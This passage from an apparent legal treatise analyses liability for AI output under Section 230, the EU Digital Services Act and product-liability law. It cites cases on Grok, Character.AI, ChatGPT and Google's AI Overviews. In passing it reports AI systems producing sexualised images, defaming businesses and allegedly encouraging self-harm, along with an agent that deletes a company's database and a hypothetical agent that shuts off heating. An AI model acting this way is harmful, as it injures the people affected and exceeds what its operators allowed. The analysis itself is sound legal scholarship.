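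Under Section 230, what a platform knows about a post hardly affects its liability for it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but more advertisements appeared and he received death threats. A federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable even for what it left up after his calls. The court reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would delete anything that anyone objected to. Section 230 has exceptions, notably for federal crimes and intellectual property.

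Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for content it stores at a user's request if it does not actually know the content is illegal, or removes it promptly once it does. To be protected from damages claims, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that a platform keeps its protection even if it knows that some users upload illegal material, because the knowledge must concern a particular item.

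Under Article 16, a notice gives a host that knowledge if a diligent host could see from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal. A host that leaves its complaints to an AI agent can therefore hardly argue that it lacked knowledge because no employee read them.

Suppose the trader whom the profile firm wrongly called insolvent complains to the company that hosts the firm's website and encloses an extract from the official register. In the United States, the hosting company can ignore him. In the EU, it risks losing its protection from liability if it ignores him, and national law then determines whether it owes him anything. It may keep that protection if he denies the claim without sending evidence.

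### Adding to what users supply

Because a service can be responsible for content "in part", American courts have had to decide how much it may add before the content becomes its own. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing website made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from set answers about whom they would live with. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop the resulting discriminatory listings. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in a free-text box.

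Under this *material contribution* test, a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A service that corrects a user's spelling keeps its protection, but one that deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting loses it, because the edit turns a harmless sentence into a libel.

Most courts have held that a platform does not make content its own by recommending it. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which the Second Circuit protected Facebook even though its algorithms had suggested material from Hamas to users.

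The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's "For You" page had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, which the Constitution protects. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech and not information provided by another. It suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video.

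The weakness in this reasoning is that section 230 protects services from being treated as publishers, and publishers choose what to print. A newspaper expresses something by its choice of readers' letters, but the letters are still the readers' work. If every choice made the chosen content the service's own, little of the protection would survive. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit applied that protection to Facebook's algorithms in a case about a racist mass shooting, so the appeals courts remain divided. The division does little to help the operator of a writing agent, because a new sentence is easier to treat as the service's own speech than a video someone else made.

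### Whether section 230 covers AI output

The argument for covering AI output is that a model only presents other people's writing in a new way. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) gives this some support. Google's search results had run together two neighbouring entries from a list of Texas court cases, so a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a case he had nothing to do with. The Sixth Circuit held that section 230 protected Google, whose software had only cut and arranged someone else's text. Google could argue that an AI summary does the same thing at greater length, and a chatbot's developer could add that the user supplied the prompt. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expects courts to keep extending the protection as far as they can.

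But every word at issue in *O'Kroley* came from the source. When a model writes a sentence that appears in no source, it is hard to name anyone else who provided it. Justice Gorsuch made this point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, saying that AI-generated content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*).

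Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's argument that people, like chatbots, make sentences by rearranging words and patterns they have met before, and that this does not excuse them from libel. The article comes from a law firm that represents Robby Starbuck against Google, but the argument is still a good one. The firm also wrote in February 2026 that no court had yet extended section 230 to AI output.

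The developer can point to the user's prompt more persuasively when the user asked for something unlawful. Even then, the words "in part" allow a court to find that there were two creators. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, took roughly that view in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck* had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Swindlers had placed the advertisements, allegedly using a Meta generative AI tool that adds new text and images. The complaint counted at least 86 versions featuring one well-known Wall Street strategist, who had nothing to do with the scheme. Seeborg's opinion, reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), describes a test by a Reuters journalist. He asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. It produced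 one and added claims of its own, such as a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg thought the tool would not have produced such language without the swindlers' ideas, but that the language was still Meta's creation. He refused to dismiss the case under section 230.

On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent advertisements. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) interprets the two rulings to mean that section 230 may still cover text that a model repeats from a user or an index, but not new text.

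For the profile firm, the position is probably this:

| What the firm's page contains | Section 230 | Article 6 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's own review of the trader | Protects the firm | Protects the firm until it knows that the review is unlawful |
| A false report that the agent copied word for word from another website | Probably protects the firm | Probably does not apply, because no user asked the firm to store the report |
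| The agent's own summary of that report | Unsettled | Probably does not apply |
| A claim that arose because the agent confused two companies | Probably does not protect the firm | Does not apply |

The trader's complaint belongs in the last row. The firm would have a stronger legal position if the mistake had come from someone else's website, but the trader would be harmed just as much.

*Bouck* never reached an appeals court. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed it under a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had got past section 230 by arguing that the false statements were Meta's, and that argument brought their case under the securities statute.

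### What Meta knew about its advertisements

Seeborg's March ruling also dealt with knowledge, because the plaintiffs accused Meta of helping the fraud and had to show that Meta knew of it. Meta replied that it had not known what was in the advertisements because it relied heavily on automated systems to review them. Seeborg called this response "confounding" and wrote that Meta's choice to screen with software did not entitle it to plead ignorance. He added that the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer actual knowledge from their having passed the review.

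Goldman rightly objects that the judge never explained when a machine's review gives a company knowledge, or whether leaving the review to software is a form of wilful blindness. Software that passes an absurd advertisement has failed to detect the problem, which is usually evidence of a bad check and only weak evidence of what anyone knew. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Studco*, where thousands of warnings that no employee read did not give a credit union knowledge. The ruling would not help the trader much, since nothing about his page looks absurd.

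Seeborg's second theory was that Meta may have learned of the fraud when a swindler asked its tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. If that were right, every developer would know the contents of every prompt sent to its tool. It is more plausible that some requests are so plainly criminal that a developer should build its tool to refuse them, but that is an argument about carelessness rather than knowledge.

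### Early dismissals and Congress

Section 230 has mattered to platforms partly because it ends cases before either side has to hand over documents. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts now seem more reluctant to apply it that early to claims about generative AI.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a service cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its section 230 defence. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) says in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will face long and expensive lawsuits as a result. Masnick and Beadon, who run the technology blog Techdirt, likewise see the quick dismissal of weak cases as the main point of the statute. People suing over AI output will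 see the ruling as an advantage, because a case that continues gives them access to the company's test results and complaint records.

The protection is still strong where the content comes entirely from others. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge used section 230 in September to dismiss claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while it was full of fraudulent cryptocurrency apps.

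Congress could settle the matter for AI but appears not to have done so. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have denied the protection to AI-generated content, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection.

### The Munich and Berlin judgments

In Germany, two regional courts gave nearly opposite descriptions of Google's AI Overviews within four days. The first decision, LG München I (2026), came on 28 May and concerned a claim by two related Munich publishing companies. When someone typed the name of one company's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, and included advice for readers on what to do.

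The summary had mixed up the publishers with other businesses. It relied on a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, and the warning did not mention the publishers. On 2 February the publishers' lawyers emailed a formal complaint to Google, which replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and Google asked for more information three weeks later.

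German case law treats an ordinary search engine leniently. It has to act only once a complaint has shown it an obvious violation, because it has no contact with the websites it lists and people could hardly use the internet without it. Google asked for the same treatment. The Munich court refused, for these reasons:

- The summary had its own wording and structure, and contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages.
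- Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- Google could compare each summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.
- People can search the internet perfectly well without AI summaries.

The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement and held that the safe harbour in Article 6 did not apply. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a self-contained statement gives readers no reason to check it, and that many people likewise read only a newspaper's front page. It added that the feature would be far less useful if readers had to open every link.

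The court also gave the summary's opinions less weight than a person's, which counted against the publisher. Calling a business dubious is partly an opinion, and German law protects opinions strongly. But an algorithm had produced this one, so it did not express anyone's conviction.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not award damages and, as in the Kiel case, the order did not depend on fault. Article 6(4) allows courts to order even a protected host to stop a violation, so the finding that the words were Google's own would matter more in a later claim for damages, where a host could otherwise rely on the safe harbour. The court did not decide whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice.

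LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June, concerned an AI that listed cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes when users asked for them, and linked to their sellers. A company in a perfume group argued that this infringed the group's trade marks. The published text omits the defendant's name, but the features it describes are Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode.

To infringe an EU trade mark, a company must use it in its own commercial communication and have some control over that use. The Berlin court found that Google met neither condition and refused the injunction. It reasoned that an ordinary user would recognise the summary as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write its own content. It also found that Google did not control the summary's content, which depended on what information from other websites fitted the question.

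The two results are compatible. The sellers of imitation perfumes presumably compare their products with the famous brands, so the summaries in the Berlin case repeated what other websites said, whereas the worst accusations in the Munich case came from no other source. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not complaining about Google's failure to act after a warning. The Berlin court did not discuss the Digital Services Act, and whether a company "uses" a trade mark is a narrower question than whether it has made a statement.

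The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Munich court held that only Google could influence the output, while the Berlin court held that Google had no decisive influence on it. Both are right in a sense, because Google controls the system but does not choose each sentence. For false statements, the Munich view is more convincing. Users may well regard the overview as a summary of other pages, as the Berlin court held, but those who do will be all the more misled by an accusation that none of those pages makes. The Munich court also noted that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never accused them of anything.

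Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. No appeal decision appears to have followed in either case.

### Hosts that look for illegal content

A safe harbour that depends on knowledge gives hosts the same reason Prodigy's competitors once had not to check what users post. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act is meant to remove that reason. A host does not lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. Article 8 bars any general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store.

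Article 7 protects a hosting company's search for illegal content, but not its failure to act on what it finds. If an employee finds a page that is obviously illegal, the company knows about it and has to act. Article 7 does not settle whether an automated flag that no employee has read also counts as knowledge.

On 2 December 2025, the EU Court of Justice greatly weakened the safe harbour in cases involving personal data. In *Russmedia*, someone placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

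An hour would normally have been quick enough under the older rules that Article 6 replaced. But the court held that those rules did not protect the marketplace from a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in its advertisements, partly because its terms let it reuse and distribute the advertisements for its own purposes. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before they appeared. It also had to check whether the advertiser was the person described and, if not, refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied.

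The court denied that this amounted to general monitoring, but a marketplace probably cannot find the sensitive advertisements without scanning all of them. In practice, software will do the scanning, and a marketplace that publishes everything unread can no longer defend itself by showing that it reacted quickly.

*Russmedia* gives the trader some help. The privacy law protects him because he is an individual, whereas the Munich publishers were companies and could not use it. Insolvency is not a category of sensitive data, so the duty to check in advance would probably not extend to it. But the trader could still argue that a website which uses his data for its own purposes cannot use the host's safe harbour as a defence to a privacy claim.

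### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The United States has its own notice rule for intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

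The 48 hours run from when the platform receives the request. The Commission need not prove that any employee read it or believed it, so a platform gains nothing by leaving its inbox unattended. This makes the duty much easier to enforce than a rule about knowledge, but also easier to abuse, because a platform that has two days to decide and faces a penalty for being late has good reason to remove lawful pictures too. The Act protects platforms that remove too much in good faith but does not require them to give the person who posted the image a chance to object.

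The duty applies mainly to services that offer the public a forum for user-generated content. A website that only generates images for the person who requests them may fall outside it, even if its images cause the problem.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, generates images and posts them from its account on X, a social network that belongs to the same group of companies. Around the end of 2025, users began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. A woman suing as Jane Doe says in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI in California on 23 January, that these images can never be erased. ABA Journal reports that she had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and that Grok allegedly changed it to show her in a revealing bikini.

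According to the complaint, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, or about 20,000 an hour, and between 41% and 65% of them (1.8 to 2.9 million) were sexualised. The Take It Down Act's removal duty was not yet in force, but it would have done little against this volume. Each woman would have had to find the images of herself, and removing one does not stop Grok from making a slightly different one a minute later. The Act also covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so a picture of Doe in a bikini would probably not qualify.

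A user requested each image, xAI's model made it, and X displayed it. The argument that section 230 does not protect xAI is strong. Doe's original photograph was harmless, and the model added the part she objects to, much as deleting "not" created the libel in the *Roommates* example. xAI would reply that the user thought of the change, but under Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*, that would not make the image any less xAI's creation.

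X has a better argument, because it could say that the image came from "another" provider, xAI. But if a court accepted that, a corporate group could protect the display of its AI's output simply by putting the model and the website in separate companies. A court might look instead at who controls Grok's account. In the EU, Article 6 does not protect a host if the user who supplied the content acted under the host's authority or control, and X would have difficulty showing that Grok did not. The Berlin court's idea of a new search format would not help X much either, because no website had contained the picture before Grok made it.

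No court appears to have ruled on section 230 in any of the Grok cases. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected an answer on section 230 from a suit that three Tennessee teenagers filed in March. They allege that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Much of the argument so far has been about where the cases should be heard. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wants a proposed class action by four people moved from California to Texas. In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of a woman's separate suit to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

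Regulators have moved faster than the courts. In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The duty to assess and reduce such risks under the Digital Services Act is separate from the safe harbour, and the Commission can enforce it without showing that X knew of any particular image.

A Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images took effect on 1 August. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), xAI sued to stop the law, and in September a judge refused to suspend it while the case continues. xAI is asking a federal appeals court to review that decision. It had told the judge that it would switch off features for Minnesota users for fear of fines.

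### Knowing that customers copy

Section 230 does not cover copyright, which has its own American safe harbour. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an internet provider can avoid damages for its customers' copying if, among other things, it has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers and reasonably enforces it. Cox Communications, which sells internet access to millions of homes, had such a policy but enforced it too loosely to qualify. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company sent Cox more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers' internet addresses to illegal copying.

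Sony and other music companies argued that Cox was liable because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing. A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. As Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains, a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowledge alone is not enough. Cox had specific knowledge, because each notice identified a particular account, but it had not encouraged anyone to copy music, and most people use an internet connection for lawful purposes.

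Losing the safe harbour did not make Cox liable. According to the syllabus to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act still lets a provider argue that its conduct was not infringing. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, she was also concerned about the incentives that the safe harbour was meant to create. Her concern is reasonable, because a provider that faces no liability for what it knows has little reason to cut anyone off.

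The ruling should help a developer whose customers use a general-purpose model to copy protected pictures. Even if the developer knows that this happens every day, a copyright owner would have to show that the developer encouraged the copying or built the model for that purpose.

The safe harbour will help much less if the developer or operator made the copy itself. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so the main question is who made the copy. In a 2008 case about a remote video recorder, the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the record button, not the cable company whose machines stored the recording, had made the copy. If the profile firm's agent puts a photographer's picture on the trader's page without being told to, no customer has chosen to make the copy, and the firm is the obvious defendant.

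## Product liability, where the maker's state of mind matters less

*Product liability* makes manufacturers, and sometimes sellers, pay for harm caused by defective products. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In principle, it usually does not matter what anyone at the company knew about the defect.

The leading American case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a home power tool when the wood flew out and struck his head. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable, so that the cost of such injuries would fall on the companies that sell the products rather than on people who cannot protect themselves.

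Product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, and courts have seldom applied it to words. Where it does apply, it seems to suit AI agents well, because a court does not have to find a person who knew about an output that nobody read.

### Defects and how courts test for them

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that runs the heating in people's homes and tries to keep their bills low. On a freezing night, while the owners are away, the agent turns off the boiler and the pipes burst. American law recognises three kinds of defect that might explain this:

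| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | One customer's copy became corrupted during installation and misreads the thermometer |
| Design | Every copy is unsafe because of how the maker designed it | The agent has no minimum temperature |
| Warning | The maker did not give reasonable warnings or instructions about a foreseeable risk | The agent cannot control one common type of boiler, and the maker did not tell buyers |

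Since care is no defence to a manufacturing defect, claimants would like to put every harmful AI output in that category. Whether they can depends on whether the intended design is the trained model or the behaviour the developer wanted. If it is the model, every customer received exactly what the developer designed, including its tendency to make mistakes, but if it is the wanted behaviour, every harmful mistake departs from the design and the developer would be liable for all of them. Courts will probably prefer the first reading, because the second would leave few cases for the rules on design defects to cover.

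Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary user would expect. People know without an expert's help that a heating system should not let the pipes freeze. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot, because people disagree about how far they can trust one.

Under the *risk-utility test*, a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and usually asks whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Suppose 100,000 homes use the heating agent, and 40 of them flood each winter, causing €8,000 of damage each. A minimum temperature of 5°C would prevent 30 of the floods, saving €240,000, and the extra gas would cost about €1 per home, or €100,000 in total. The design without a minimum is therefore defective under this test. California accepts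 either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The risk-utility calculation closely resembles the Hand formula for negligence. The American Law Institute's current Restatement brings the two even closer by limiting design and warning claims to foreseeable risks. A maker can then argue, as it would in a negligence case, that no reasonable company would have anticipated the floods. Some courts have kept the tests distinct by assuming that the maker knew everything about the danger that had been discovered by the time of the trial. In those courts, a company that reasonably missed the problem could defeat a negligence claim and still lose on the design claim.

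### Garcia and the line between an app and its words

Software makers have a more basic defence, that they do not sell products at all. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory was that software is a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected that argument for a chatbot.

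Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months and withdrew from his family, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that the app had been rated suitable for 12-year-olds. The company answered that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims.

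On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Futurism reports that she also thought the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. Her ruling on this point was provisional, and Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* quotes her as "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage". She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

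Courts separated products from the ideas in them before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia, then picking and eating wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

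A missing age check clearly concerns the app itself, but the chatbot's sentences are harder to classify. They look less like a book's ideas because no author chose them, yet a claimant who objects to them is still objecting to content. The easiest claims to bring under Conway's ruling are therefore about the safeguards around the model.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Conway refused in July 2025 to send the question to an appeals court early, according to the National Law Review, and the case settled on 7 January 2026, according to swspeech.pages.dev. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope, though he also thinks such suits could extinguish the AI industry. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places the ruling in a wider trend, since judges had already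 examined the design of social media platforms in the same way.

### Later cases and bills

The next important rulings may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the ChatGPT suits, the claimants use the consumer-expectation test, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

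OpenAI also failed to stop a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. But The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a dispute about an overlapping state case, not about whether ChatGPT is a product. No appeals court appears to have decided whether any chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech.

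OpenAI has already brought foreseeability back as a defence, in a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what he planned. That is a good answer to a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone about him, but a weaker one to a claim about design, for which the maker need only have foreseen that some users would ask for help with violence.

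American lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*. The most relevant proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would make developers strictly liable to non-users if a model did something that would be a civil wrong or a crime if a human did it. Neither bill appears to have become law.

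### The new European Directive

In Europe, legislation has largely settled whether software is a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

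The Directive defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. Under the Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, information is not a product. This follows a 2021 ruling by the EU Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper whose health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

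If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the answer is information. The injured person would reply that the software is defective because it produces dangerous advice. The Directive does not settle the question, but the second argument seems better because a chatbot is made to produce words, while a newspaper only carries someone's words.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and how its ability to learn after sale affects its safety. Suppose the heating agent was safe when the owners bought it but learned from their habits to put low bills above everything else. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product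 safe, so a disclaimer like the one that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would help a manufacturer much less here.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. Control lasts as long as they can supply updates, so a developer that runs an agent on its own servers has control for practically the agent's whole life. A developer that hands over its software and gives up any means of updating it is in a better legal position, although its customers may be less safe. It remains liable for defects that were there at the start.

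### Proving a defect in a system nobody can explain

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. Under Article 9, once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require it in a form that people can understand, which matters when the evidence is a log of several million lines. Article 10 then obliges the court to presume that the product was defective if

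- the company does not disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the product is technically complex and proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its connection to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

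This could change the result in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced almost beyond doubt. Suppose experts simulate 100 freezing nights in the flooded house, and the agent turns off the boiler in 60 of them. That would probably not convince a judge under the ordinary standard, but it should be enough to show that a defect is likely.

The maker's knowledge becomes relevant again under the *development-risk defence*. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market and under the company's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so if a researcher has published a paper on the flaw, the company cannot excuse itself by showing that none of its engineers read it.

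This defence should rarely succeed for developers of AI agents, because people have known for years that these systems behave unpredictably, even if nobody foresaw a particular mistake. Developers will still want to use it whenever an agent surprises them. The profile firm could not use the defence for an error rate that it had measured itself.

Member states can exclude the defence. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025), Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others keep it.

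### Late states and an abandoned proposal

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 states must have in force by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished this work, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and twelve that had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. The law applies from 9 December. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

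An Austrian whose pipes burst in January may therefore have to sue under the old national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, but courts must interpret national law to fit it as far as they can. A state that is late in implementing it may have to compensate people who lose out. England is outside the EU and still has a 1987 Act based on the older rules. It is unclear whether software supplied online is a product under that Act.

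In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that require fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. According to the article, a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough.

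Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive for the July 2026 intrusions, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. OpenAI could also argue that it was still testing the models and had not put them on the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes that harm during testing is now part of the European debate, and one Green member wants a new act to cover it.

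### When an operator becomes a manufacturer

The Directive defines "manufacturer" broadly, so an operator that rents a model and writes instructions for it may be one without realising it. The definition includes anyone who puts their own name or trade mark on a product and anyone who develops a product for their own use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people. The profile firm sells no agent, but it has built one for its own use around a rented model, so it is probably a manufacturer too.

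An operator can also become the maker by *substantially modifying* someone else's product. If product-safety law does not define a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard. Instructing a general-purpose model to write business profiles probably would not qualify, because its developer expects such uses. An operator probably would meet the test by turning a customer-service agent into an adviser on medicine doses and switching off its safety filters.

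The model's developer can also be liable, because a model inside another firm's agent is a component. If the component was defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the operator told the agent to minimise bills and set no minimum temperature. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Someone who builds a commercial agent on a free model from hobbyists bears any liability alone, because the hobbyists are exempt.

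### Why the trader gets nothing

Even if the profile firm is a manufacturer, the trader it wrongly called insolvent cannot use the Directive to recover his lost business. The Directive covers death and injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the destruction of data that is not used professionally. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database either, because it is a company and used the data for business. A family whose agent deleted their photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, but not if they could restore them from a backup for free.

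The trader would have a better argument if the false page made him ill, because the Directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. If he developed severe depression after his suppliers stopped dealing with him, he could claim for that and for the income he lost through the illness. The firm would answer that the page is information, and that his suppliers' decisions, not the software, made him ill.

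American law produces much the same result. Under the *economic loss rule*, claimants generally cannot use strict product liability for purely financial harm, which they must pursue through contract or other parts of tort law. He could argue that the page is like an aeronautical chart because suppliers use it as a tool for deciding who gets credit. That might make it a product, but he would still have lost only money, so his claim remains one for defamation.

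### Punitive damages

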